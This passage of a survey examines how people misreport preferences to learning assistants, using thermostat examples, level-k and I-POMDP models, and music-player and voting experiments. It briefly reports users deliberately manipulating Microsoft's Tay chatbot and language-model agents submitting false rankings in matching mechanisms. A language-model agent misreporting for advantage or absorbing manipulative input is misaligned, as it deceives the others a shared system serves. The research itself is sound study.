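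Both schemes therefore fit the teachers who share one utility function better than they fit Ana and Ben. *Carrot and Stick* warns that its assumption may fail when preferences are polarised, and its model ignores any interest people have in the result beyond their payment. In an office full of people like Ben, paying people for agreement would give Ana a reason to claim that she likes 24 °C.

Bonuses for careful work address carelessness rather than deliberate misreporting. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) check whether each annotator's answers are consistent with one another and use the result to set bonuses. This check can expose someone who clicks at random, but Ben would pass it if he always answered as if his ideal were 28 °C.

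A system can reward honesty with influence instead of money if it can later check what people reported. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) study workers who report on matters such as traffic jams and want their reports to carry weight. The platform later compares the reports with data from road sensors and gives accurate workers more weight in the next round. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then in the workers' interest, and that the platform's average shortfall compared with relying on the most accurate worker tends to zero. This method would not work for Ana's preferred office temperature, because no sensor can check it.

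## The case for models that let people respond a little

Payments and trial periods change what people gain by exaggerating. A designer who can't arrange either can instead model people as thinking only a limited number of steps ahead. Such models fall between the fixed choice rule and the full game, and many of them still let the assistant plan with a POMDP.

### One level at a time

Level-k reasoning builds such a model in steps. A level-0 person ignores the assistant's learning, and a level-0 assistant is the best response to level-0 people. A level-1 person responds to a level-0 assistant, a level-1 assistant responds to level-1 people, and so on. The designer picks a level k, derives the choice rules for level-k people one level at a time, and then computes the best assistant for people who follow those rules.

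This last step is a POMDP for any finite k. Each choice rule responds to an imagined assistant one level down, whose policy the designer has already computed, so the rule stays the same whatever policy she installs. A level-1 person may care what the imagined assistant believes, but that belief follows from actions everybody has seen, so the designer can add it to the state.

In the office with long dials, Ana and Ben don't know each other's ideals, which vary around 22 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. At level 0, people dial their ideals and the assistant averages the readings. As before, a level-1 person doubles her distance from 22, and a level-1 assistant halves that distance before averaging. A level-2 person expects the halving, so she doubles her distance once more. Ben, whose ideal is 24, dials 24 at level 0, 26 at level 1, 30 at level 2 and 38 at level 3.

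If the dial ends at 34, a level-3 Ben turns it all the way up, and so does anyone with a warmer ideal temperature, so the assistant can no longer tell these people apart.

### When one extra level is enough

With one human and a shared reward, the levels of reasoning can converge quickly. Lazarski and Fisac study a task in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks, and only the person knows which of two shapes she wants. Two blocks are already in place. Shape A needs two more at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A level-0 person who wants A puts her block at the side. If she wants B, both positions are equally good, so she starts at the side half the time.

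Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of b. After it sees the person place a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises this to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot assumes her to be. For b = 0.2 the limit is 1/3, so the robot still considers B more likely and puts the last block on top. If she starts on top, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes B. A person who wants A therefore cannot get it whenever b is below 1/3.

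A level-1 person thinks about how this robot will react. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1, and she imagines a slightly noisy robot with β = 1. If she wants B, she expects an average score of 1.76 from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side, because a block on top makes the robot certain that she wants B. If she wants A, she expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top. A block at the side therefore signals A, and a robot that expects a highly rational level-1 person becomes almost certain that she wants A.

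Signalling loses no reward here, because both opening moves serve B equally well. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one extra level is enough for an optimal equilibrium whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward. The computing time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

The extra level makes the robot less accurate if people are at level 0. With b = 0.2, the level-0 robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time. The level-1 robot is always right with level-1 people but only 60% of the time with level-0 people, because half of those who want B start at the side and get A. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a robot that responds more strongly to people's cues gives them more control, even if its model of them is wrong. Someone who wanted B and got A can learn to start on top, whereas someone who wants A can do nothing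 to get it from the level-0 robot.

### Several people who reason about one another

With several people, a level-1 Ana must make assumptions about Ben as well as about the assistant. In the simplest version, everybody at level k assumes everybody else is at level k − 1. At each level, the designer then solves one planning problem for each possible reward of each person, plus one for the assistant. For ten people with five possible rewards each, reaching level 3 takes 150 problems for the people and four for the assistant. The people's problems are harder than with one human, because Ana doesn't know Ben's reward and so faces a POMDP of her own.

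The number of problems grows only linearly with the level, because everyone shares the same assumptions and the designer can reuse each solution. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) achieves a similar reduction for two agents who both see the whole state.

If people may hold different views of one another, the saving disappears. Suppose Ana considers five possible models of each of her nine colleagues and of the assistant, and each of those models includes five models of each of ten others. There are then (5 × 10)² = 2,500 models at the second level and, if the pattern continues, 125,000 at the third.

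*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, for this kind of reasoning. Its hidden state includes the state of the world and a model of each other agent. A model may be as simple as a fixed set of action probabilities, or it may describe an agent with its own preferences and beliefs, including beliefs about the first agent. To make the problem computable, the nesting has to stop at some level, where an agent treats everyone else as noise. If each level considers at most M models, solving level l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs, according to the paper.

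A game with two doors shows what the noise model loses. The player gains 10 if she opens the door with a prize behind it and loses 100 if she opens the door with a tiger behind it. She can also listen for the tiger, which loses her 1, but the growl seems to come from the wrong side 15% of the time. With one turn left, opening a door is better than listening only if she is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl makes her 85% sure, and two from the same side make her 97% sure.

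Suppose a second player may open a door between the growls, which puts the tiger behind a random door. If the first player treats this as noise that occurs with a 20% chance each turn, she is only 95% sure where the tiger is after two growls. She also can't learn during the game how the second player behaves. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that an agent with an explicit model of the other player does at least as well as one that treats the other player as noise, and usually better.

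They prefer this approach to computing equilibria because a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and because an equilibrium doesn't specify what to do if others depart from it. However, the agent must maintain beliefs about beliefs. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains that beliefs nested two or more deep may need an unlimited number of variables to write down. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains that to interpret another agent's actions, an agent must work out that agent's plans, and planning in turn requires predicting how beliefs will change. The office case is easier, provided that everyone sees every reading and starts with the same prior, because Ana can then calculate the imagined assistant's belief exactly and needs no probability distribution over it.

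In *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, Woodward and Wood (2012) proposed the framework for robots that learn from human teachers. The robot would track the task, the teacher's beliefs and what the teacher thinks the robot believes. Woodward and Wood predict, but do not show experimentally, that useful conversations would follow without special programming. For example, if the teacher keeps explaining a step the robot already understands, the robot might interrupt to ask about another. They also warn that computation grows exponentially with the depth of nesting and the planning horizon, and they leave open how deep the nesting should go and which model to use at the lowest level.

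### A person with fixed expectations of the assistant

A designer can also stop the nesting by modelling the person as having a simple expectation about the assistant. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies a machine that proposes each action and a human who either allows it or takes a penalty to override it. The paper's "machine-optimistic" human assumes that the machine will agree with her from the next step on. She overrides a proposal if it is worse than her own best action by more than the penalty.

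The human's rule depends on the machine's proposal but not on its actual future policy, so the machine can plan with a POMDP, in this case a Bayes-adaptive one. The unknown features in its hidden state are the human's biases and her penalty for overriding.

In one simulation, a self-driving car takes a person to lunch. She prefers the vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where she gives in to temptation. The result depends on what it costs her to override the car:

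- At 0.2 or less, she overrides it whenever she disagrees and ends up eating doughnuts.
- Between 0.21 and 0.4, she rejects the shortest route but accepts a detour that avoids the shop and takes two extra steps.
- Above 0.4, she lets the car take the shortest route.

In the middle case, the car first tried the shortest route, learned from her override and switched to the detour.

In a second simulation, moves failed 10% of the time, but the human believed that straight moves failed 55% of the time and that diagonal moves always failed. The machine inferred her beliefs within about 10 of the 100 steps. It then earned more than she would have alone, and more than a machine that ignored her beliefs. When the human had the correct model and the machine had the wrong one, it learned from her overrides to do about as well as she did.

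De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, point out that Çelikok and colleagues' machine already knows the reward. Their own assistant learns both the reward and the person's biases while giving advice. Their simulated person first picks an action by the Boltzmann rule and then may switch to the one the assistant suggests, with a probability that depends on how much better it looks to her. In an inventory task with 20 runs, people with this assistant earned 185.5 on average, compared with 123.7 without help and 187.6 for a machine that knew the true reward and made all the decisions.

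In both papers, the simulated people behaved according to the kind of model the assistant used, so the experiments don't show what happens when that model is wrong. Each assistant also served only one person.

### Noisy players who respond to one another

Level-k people respond to imagined behaviour. In a quantal response equilibrium, people respond noisily to what the others really do. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) defines it as a set of choice rules in which each player's probabilities are a noisy response to the values that result from everyone else's rules. In the most common version, the noisy response is Boltzmann-rational:

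π_i(a) ∝ exp(β × V_i(a; π_−i))

V_i is the expected value of action a to person i when the others follow their policies π_−i.

Suppose two colleagues, Cara and Dev, share another office that is now at 22 °C. Cara's ideal is 23 and Dev's is 24, and each knows the other's. They decide at the same moment whether to press "warmer", and each press raises the temperature by one degree. If Dev presses with probability q, pressing is worth 1 − 2q more to Cara than not pressing. If Cara presses with probability p, pressing is worth 3 − 2p more to Dev. With β = 1, an equilibrium has to satisfy both equations at once:

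p = 1/(1 + exp(2q − 1)) and q = 1/(1 + exp(2p − 3)).

| | Cara presses | Dev presses |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (ignores the other person) | 73% | 95% |
| Level 1 | 29% | 82% |
| Level 2 | 34% | 92% |
| Level 3 | 30% | 91% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 30% | 92% |

The levels approach the equilibrium quickly in this game. When Cara didn't press, an assistant that assumed level 0 would take this as evidence that she was comfortable, although she was probably leaving the job to Dev.

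As in the earlier contest for the desk by the window, a designer could solve this game once and use the result as a fixed joint rule, because the buttons control the room directly. But if Cara and Dev also respond to what the assistant will do with their presses, the assistant's policy becomes part of V_i. The designer then has to find a fixed point, where the human rules and the assistant's policy are all responses to one another, so she can't fix the human rules first and plan afterwards.

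Finding a fixed point can be hard even in a one-shot game between one fully rational player and one noisy player, a setting that resembles an assistant with a single human. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) proves that this problem is PPAD-hard in general. The class PPAD includes computing Nash equilibria, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for its hardest problems.

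Some games have no simple fixed point. In the office with unlimited dials, if the assistant divides by some factor to correct for exaggeration, people's best reply is always to exaggerate by twice that factor, so the two sides can't settle on the same factor.

### Learning from repeated rounds

People and assistants might adapt to each other gradually instead of solving for an equilibrium. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for doing this in a repeated assistance game. They define regret as the shortfall, after T rounds, from 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP.

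The 63% comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a list that pairs each human action with a reply, and the human chooses whichever pair suits her current preference. Adding another pair helps less when the list already offers good choices. Objectives with this property are called submodular, and efficient methods can achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best result.

The human's algorithm plans for both parties but seldom changes its plan. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and adjusts when the human's plan changes. Over T rounds, regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code the human can use to signal a new policy to the assistant through actions, regret grows only as T^(1/2), and halving the average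 shortfall takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on this T^(1/2) rate by more than logarithmic factors.

All of these results assume that the human and the assistant share a reward. They don't apply to Ana and Ben, because Ana has no reason to run an algorithm that maximises their combined welfare. They also require the assistant to observe the reward after every round, which it can't do in the office.

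### Guessing the level

A designer who uses a level-k model has to guess k, and the safer guess depends on whether people share a reward. When they do, guessing one level too low is never worse than guessing one level too high, because the theorem in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* holds at every level.

In the averaging office the opposite is true. If people are at level j and the assistant expects level k, it moves the room 2^(j−k) times as far from 22 °C as it should. The expected total loss is

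4 + 4(2^(j−k) − 1)².

This matches the earlier losses of 4 for a correct guess, 8 for a guess one level too low and 5 for a guess one level too high. A guess two levels off gives a loss of 40 if it is too low and 6.25 if it is too high. However high the guess, the loss stays below 8, which is the loss from leaving the room at 22 and ignoring the dials.

The assistant could instead treat each person's level as part of the hidden state. Suppose it considers levels 0, 1 and 2 equally likely and sees a reading of 26 °C. The person's ideal could be 26, 24 or 23, depending on her level. Bayes' rule gives these ideals probabilities of 21%, 46% and 33%, so the average estimate is 24.1 °C. If she gives the same reading every day, more readings add no information. De Peuter and Kaski cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it isn't always possible to separate a person's biases from her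 reward using her behaviour alone.

A designer can use data from a whole group to estimate the typical level, though individuals may still differ. For example, if people's ideal temperatures, measured when they are alone, have a standard deviation of 2 °C and their readings on the shared dial have a standard deviation of 4 °C, they are doubling their distances from the mean on average.

She might also choose the level that best predicts what people do, but a model that predicts behavior better can infer rewards less accurately, as the earlier nine-observation example showed. She could instead fit the model to infer rewards accurately, but she would need examples in which the true rewards are known, and the fitting is harder because every inference compares one reward with all the others.

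Even a correct estimate can go out of date. If level-1 people discover that the assistant now halves their distances from 22, they can double those distances again, which raises the expected loss from 4 back to 8.

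## Do people change their behaviour when a system learns from it?

If people keep adjusting to an assistant's corrections, no fixed model of them will stay accurate for long. A fixed choice rule implies that two people who get the same service will behave alike, even if they believe different things about how the system learns. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction with a music player in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*.

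They compare two kinds of listener. One follows a "naive policy" and always does whatever has the highest immediate payoff. She is the myopic human in the non-strategic model, but without the noise. The other is strategic and maximises her total payoff over all future songs, given her beliefs about the algorithm.

### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, leaving out those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme results. Each person listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose the songs at random, so nothing a listener did affected what came next. The researchers varied only what they told people:

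- Before the first session, they told half of the participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population.
- Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes. They told another that it would pay more attention to dwell time, meaning how long a listener stays with each song. They asked a third group to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

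This is close to the earlier thought experiment of replacing the assistant's policy with another that would have led to the same events so far. If the listeners had followed fixed rules, the descriptions would have made no difference.

People in the likes group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the dwell group. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. After adjusting for the first session, the likes group made 2.9 more clicks per person on these buttons than the uninformed group, and the dwell group made 3.0 fewer. The dwell group's instructions did not mention likes. Its members seem to have assumed that likes normally count, and to have used them less once they heard that something else mattered more.

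Expecting recommendations also changed people's behaviour. Those who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, made 6.9 more clicks on the other controls and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these listeners sacrificed some immediate enjoyment to give the algorithm more feedback, which a myopic person would never do.

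The evidence on dwell time is weaker. Average dwell time did not differ significantly between the three information groups. Dwell time varied more from song to song in the dwell group, as we would expect if people lingered on favourites and left other songs quickly. It varied less in the likes group. But neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone told that likes matter might click "like" to be helpful. Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot explain all their results. Each participant saw only one of the two descriptions of the study's purpose and could hardly guess the other, yet which one they saw affected every outcome the researchers measured. The dwell group also changed its use of buttons that its instructions had not mentioned. Finally,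 the prospect of recommendations led people under 35 to make many more quick skips, while older people mainly made more use of likes and other controls.

The researchers found no strong evidence that information about the algorithm mattered most to listeners who expected recommendations, as it should have if they were trying to improve those recommendations. Listeners who expected none may have acted out of habit or simply followed the hint. The comparison between people who did and did not expect recommendations is therefore the better evidence, although expecting them might also make people pay more attention.

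### Shaping one's own feed

After the sessions, the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share who clearly described doing so had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them.

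The answers show that some feedback is literally false. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar music. A learner that took this thumbs-up literally would be wrong about the song but right that the participant liked the band. Other participants avoided liking songs they enjoyed, so that their feeds would not fill up with similar ones. Some used private browsing or kept several accounts.

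People who behave strategically in this way are mostly trying to teach the system. In the music-player experiment, each listener shaped only their own feed, and better recommendations for one did not make anyone else's worse. The experiment therefore shows that how people choose can depend on how they think a system learns, but not that they will exaggerate to defeat one another. When people and the system share a goal, ignoring their teaching may do little harm, as with the 60 people in the earlier grid experiment.

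Changes in behaviour can still make data misleading. Cen and colleagues give the example of a platform that tries a new algorithm and gets more likes. Users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may find them worse and be clicking "like" more often to change what the algorithm recommends.

### When people want different outcomes

*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment very similar to the office with dials. In each session, 21 students each received a position from 0 to 20 and chose a number in the same range. The outcome was the average of their numbers. Each student earned 20 points minus the distance between the outcome and their own position, and the researchers converted some of these points into money. In equilibrium, everyone with a position below 10 chooses 0 and everyone with a position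 above 10 chooses 20.

In the four sessions where students knew that the positions were evenly spread, 44.4% of choices were fully exaggerated, only 8.9% were exactly honest, and nearly half were neither. These figures leave out positions 0, 10 and 20, where the honest choice and the equilibrium choice are the same. Many students therefore fitted neither the simple honest model nor the equilibrium. About a third never chose their own number. Students exaggerated even though one person among 21 could not move the average by a full unit.

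Students further from the centre exaggerated more. The share of fully exaggerated choices was 23% for students within two units of 10, 44% for those three to six units away and 58% for those seven to nine units away. If students on both halves of the scale behaved alike, those at positions 11 to 19 who chose 20 had an average position of about 15.7. An assistant that treated 20 as their true position would be wrong by 4.3 units on average, or 2.6 °C on a dial from 16 to 28 °C.

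Exaggeration became more common once students could see the results. In the first five rounds, when they saw no outcomes, about a quarter of choices were fully exaggerated. The researchers then showed the average after every round and let each student keep the same position for five rounds. Among students who did not know how positions were distributed, the share of fully exaggerated choices rose from 30% in the first two of these rounds to 51% in the last two. When they got new positions, the share fell to 39% and then rose to 60%. These students may have learned what worked for one position rather than a general principle. Ana's task is easier because her ideal temperature does not change every five rounds.

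The students were not typical of the public. Most studied economics, and the 38% who had taken a course in game theory were more likely to exaggerate.

A strategyproof rule did not make everyone honest either. In sessions with another 84 students, the outcome was the median choice instead of the average, so nobody could gain by lying. Exactly honest choices rose to 19.6%, but they did not become more common with experience. One likely reason is that many lies make no difference under this rule. If the median is 10, someone whose position is 15 can choose 15 or 20 without changing it. But an assistant that stored the 20 and used it when that person was alone would make a mistake.

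People find some manipulations much more easily than others. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), 120 people in groups of five divided a budget among three projects. Half of the groups used the average of their proposals. The others used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added up to the whole budget. None of the 288 outcomes under the average matched what honest proposals would have produced, compared with 39 of 288 under the scaled median, where total welfare was also higher.

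The scaled median is not fully strategyproof. In two of the four sets of preferences, one person could get exactly the allocation they wanted by making the right false proposal, if the others were honest. Puppe and Rollmann report that nobody managed to exploit this. Under the average, people often recognised that they should exaggerate when the best extreme proposal was easy to identify, but less reliably when it was not. Only eight outcomes matched the simplest equilibrium. A rule that is hard to manipulate might therefore give a designer some protection, but an office assistant that averages temperatures makes it obvious which way to exaggerate.

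### Who is unaware, and for how long?

The voting experiments involved conflict but no assistant that learned people's preferences. The case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay involved both. Fickinger and colleagues point out that Tay learned from people who knew they could manipulate it, rather than from chat logs recorded "in the wild". Its creators wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users mainly wanted entertainment, and some wanted offensive entertainment.

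Tay shows that a public system can attract deliberate manipulation within a day, but not how many ordinary users would take part. It was also not a controlled experiment, and some of the pranksters might have enjoyed posting the same messages to a chatbot that learned nothing.

The contrast with recorded chat logs suggests that the non-strategic model is defensible when people don't know that a system learns from them, because they have no reason to try to influence what it learns. This defence is most plausible for data that predates the system, such as the taxi drivers' GPS records. It may also hold for a visitor who presses a thermostat button once and never finds out what the press changed.

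The assumption that people are non-strategic is much less plausible for regular users. In the music-player experiment, the prospect of recommendations affected people both above and below 35. In response, frequent users of music services gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes, while occasional users gave 1.5 more, which was not a statistically significant increase. Even participants who were told nothing about the algorithm seemed to have brought expectations from other platforms.

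People could still follow a fixed choice rule if those expectations stayed the same. A designer could then model users as believing that likes matter, whatever the new system really does. But this differs from modelling them as unaware, and the model would become wrong if the company explained its algorithm or users worked it out.

People can quickly become aware that a system learns from them when they see the results. In the voting experiment, five rounds of feedback were enough to make people exaggerate substantially more, and the player in the shared-lighting study changed their behaviour after seeing how compromise affected the room. Ana may get five rounds of feedback in a day if the temperature responds to each press. She would have far less opportunity to learn from a system that collects one survey a year and changes many things at once.

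If only some people discover how to exaggerate, the result is also unfair to the rest. In the earlier averaging office where neither person knows the other's ideal, suppose only Ana discovers how. A designer who cares only about the total loss would prefer to keep Ben unaware, because the total is 6 if only Ana exaggerates and 8 if both do. But Ben would be better off knowing, since his own loss would fall from 5 to 4.

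People can also lose out when nobody is competing with them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to start something but stay with it on impulse. One example is a person who wants calm music while working but gets absorbed in songs by a favourite singer. Suppose she listens to the singer for 30 minutes on average and to calm music for 10. A platform that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer's songs unless the listener turns them down more than two-thirds of the time.

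She gives up some immediate enjoyment with each refusal, so she will refuse often enough only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users whose planning horizon is below a critical length end up serving the algorithm's objective instead of their own. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly shorten that critical length. The platform in this model does not try to maximise the user's welfare, but an assistant that mistook listening time for preference would make the same error.

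Relying on people's unawareness is therefore reasonable when analysing old records, but hard to justify for an assistant that people use every day. The designer would have a reason not to tell users how their actions affect the assistant. Users would then be less able to correct its mistakes, and anyone who worked out how it responds could gain at the others' expense.

### Language models as users and assistants

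Even an unaware person may use software that acts strategically for them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that language-model agents with full information often gave false rankings of the partners they wanted under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to people who rank an option first. In some cases, this was likely to get them the same partner or a better one. Under a more complicated procedure, false rankings often backfired. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) provides 600 test cases for measuring such behaviour in voting, in which the evaluator knows every profitable false ballot in advance.

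Tests of language models as assistants to several people have so far examined other kinds of dishonesty. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with simulated users. Some users falsely claimed permission to see confidential information. In a separate scheduling task, some did not say when they were available until the assistant asked. The best model at scheduling, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 85.2% of cases when users gave their availability at the start and 75.0% when they revealed only part of it.

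The scheduling task does not test whether an assistant can handle users who misstate their wishes to get a better result. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work and count a meeting time as successful if it meets the constraints that all required participants stated. If Ana falsely said she couldn't attend in the morning, an assistant that moved the meeting to the afternoon for her would still be scored as fully successful.

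## Does one person's influence vanish in a large group?

People who know how to exaggerate may not bother if they share an assistant with thousands of others, because one person's input changes almost nothing. A designer could then treat everyone as non-strategic, however clever they are. This argument works for some systems, but it requires people to act alone and to lose something by lying, as well as a large group.

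### A hundred people and one thermostat

In an office of 100 people, sixty are most comfortable at 24 °C and forty at 20 °C. Each has a dial marked from 16 to 28, and the assistant sets the room to the average reading. If everyone honestly reports their preferred temperature, the room is at 22.4 °C and the total loss, measured as the sum of squared differences between the room temperature and each person's preference, is 384.

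If one person who wants 24 turns her dial to 28 instead, the room warms by 0.04 °C and her loss falls from 2.56 to 2.43, a gain of about 0.13. In an office of ten with the same mix of tastes, the same lie would warm the room by 0.4 °C and reduce her loss by 1.12. People who want 20 gain a little more by dialling 16, because the average of everyone's honest settings is further from their ideal.

| People in the office | Gain from one lie, ideal 24 | Gain from one lie, ideal 20 | Room if everyone exaggerates |
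|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.76 | 23.2 °C |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 23.2 °C |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 23.2 °C |

If colleagues can see each other's dials, a false reading might cause embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 0.2. That is enough to make honesty the only equilibrium in the office of 100, but in the office of ten everybody still exaggerates.

Without such a penalty, people turn their dials to the ends as before, however large the group is. The room settles at 23.2 °C and the total loss rises to 448. An assistant that ignored the dials and kept the room at 22 °C would do better, with a loss of 400.

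Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, explain why the last column of the table never changes. In a large group, the equilibrium is the point where the share of people who want a higher value equals the fraction of the scale below that point. Here 60% of people want more than 23.2 °C, which is 60% of the way from 16 to 28 °C.

The assistant's beliefs don't improve with numbers either, since it is wrong by 4 °C about each of the 100 people.

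The burden also has to fall specifically on lying. Suppose the assistant averages only the dials that people have set, and setting one takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.1. Before subtracting the effort, a person who wants 24 in an otherwise honest office of 100 gains only 0.05 over not taking part if she sets her dial honestly, but 0.18 if she sets it to 28. She would therefore set it only if she meant to exaggerate.

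A penalty that grows with the size of the lie works better. Suppose each person first spends a day alone at the temperature on her dial, as in the earlier scheme for encouraging honesty. Then for one shared day, those who want 24 °C exaggerate by 0.016 °C and those who want 20 °C by 0.024 °C. The exaggerations cancel, and the room stays at 22.4 °C. In general, the exaggeration is inversely proportional to both the number of people and the number of days alone per shared day. A larger group can therefore make up for less time alone, but only up to a point. With a week alone before ten years of sharing the room, 100 people would still turn their dials to the ends, and it would take about 2,500 people to bring the largest exaggeration down to half a degree.

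### Why markets are different

Economists have studied a similar question about prices. In a small market, a buyer can lower the price by pretending to want less. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, show that a consumer can generally gain by misreporting demand, but that this gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows. They prove this for economies that grow by replication, where every type of consumer multiplies in the same proportion, as in the table above. They also prove it for growing economies that approach a limit at which equilibrium prices respond continuously to small changes.

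An office temperature vote shows why continuity is needed. Suppose the office chooses among 20, 22 and 24 °C by plurality vote, with a coin toss to settle ties, and one person's ideal is 22.5 °C. If 20 and 24 are tied for first place and she votes honestly for 22, her expected loss is 4.25. If she votes for 24, it wins and her loss is 2.25. She gains 2 whether the office has a hundred people or a million, although an exact tie is less likely among a million.

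*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) turns the idea into a test for designers. A procedure passes if honesty is a dominant strategy for anyone who takes its "prices" as given, whether these are real prices or similar statistics, such as the score someone needs to get into a school. The test is weaker than strategyproofness because honesty only has to be within some small ε of the best choice once the market is large enough, and only against random reports from the others rather than every possible set of reports.

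Averaging passes this test, since the gain from a lie eventually falls below any ε as the group grows, yet universal exaggeration is still an equilibrium at every size. In most markets, people have a reason to be honest even if they take the price as given. A shopper who overstates her demand for coffee, for example, ends up with too much coffee. But someone who takes the room temperature as given gets the same room whatever she enters on the thermostat. She has no reason to choose her true preference over 28, and even the slightest influence on the temperature gives her a reason to exaggerate.

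*Convergence to Price-Taking Behavior in a Simple Market* (Rustichini, 1990) analyses a market with m buyers and m sellers who each know only their own valuation. Traders misreport by an amount on the order of 1/m, and the corresponding influence is on the order of 1/m², so doubling the market roughly halves the misreports and quarters their influence. But in the averaging office, the misreports stay at 4 °C however many people join.

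*Threshold Strategy-Proofness* studies voting, which is closer to our office example. It covers rules that treat all voters alike, and assumes that a voter's utility never changes abruptly when the outcome changes slightly. Under such rules, the possible gain from lying becomes small in large groups if and only if each voter's influence vanishes. With at least five voters, the average is the only such rule that both respects unanimous wishes and meets a lower bound on the number of voters needed to keep that gain small. By this standard, the averaging assistant is the most favourable case for the argument that large groups remove the incentive to lie, but our office would still need about 1,900 people before nobody could gain more than 0.01 by lying.

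Whether people pursue such small gains is an empirical question. The students who voted in groups of 21 often exaggerated, but that is weak evidence about groups of thousands. Renault and Trannoy point to a larger example, a French tax that firms pay to support education and training. Each firm decides which institutions receive its money, so the overall split is an average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much they pay. Firms may divide their payment as they like, but they typically give it all to one institution, especially if they are small.

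This matches the theory's prediction but doesn't prove strategic behavior, since a small firm might care about only one school or want to avoid paperwork. A laboratory experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, which Renault and Trannoy also cite, found no strong misrepresentation, and outcomes fell between those predicted for honest and strategic behavior.

### How many people can matter

A person is pivotal if her action can change the probability of an outcome by more than a chosen threshold. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, prove that the number of pivotal people cannot exceed a limit that does not depend on the size of the group. Simple majority rule reaches this limit, so no other procedure can make more people pivotal.

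In a majority vote between two temperatures, if everyone else votes as if by tossing a fair coin, one person decides the result with a probability of 8% when there are 100 others and 0.8% when there are 10,000. The probability stays above 5% only up to about 250 others. If the others each vote for 24 °C with a probability of 60%, one person's chance of deciding the result is about 1% with 100 others and practically zero with 1,000.

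The theorem limits how many people can be influential, but a few can remain influential in a group of any size. If the assistant gives half the total weight to the office manager's dial, the manager keeps that influence no matter how many colleagues join. In the French example, a large firm has more influence than a small one because it pays more tax.

Influence also depends on how many people the assistant hears from, which may be far fewer than it serves. If only ten of the 100 people set their dials, and six of them want 24 while four want 20, one of the six again gains 1.12 by lying. The active teacher selection that Freedman and colleagues studied could narrow the group this way by design, because it selects the few people most worth asking.

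A person's influence depends on what she knows as well as on the size of the group. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* uses the term "informational size" for the effect that a person's private information can have. When only a few producers are informed, they have a reason to misreport if the market equilibrium reveals everything they know, but replicating the economy makes each producer's information less important. If an assistant expects everybody near a draughty window to have similar tastes, it may learn about all of them from one person's dial, which makes that person's informational size larger than her share of the office.

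A further problem arises when an assistant keeps a separate belief about each person, because nobody is then anonymous. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, by Pesendorfer, Levine and Fudenberg, examines games between one large player and many small ones whose individual actions can be observed. The small players become negligible if the large player sees their actions with noise and the number of actions it controls stays bounded as the group grows.

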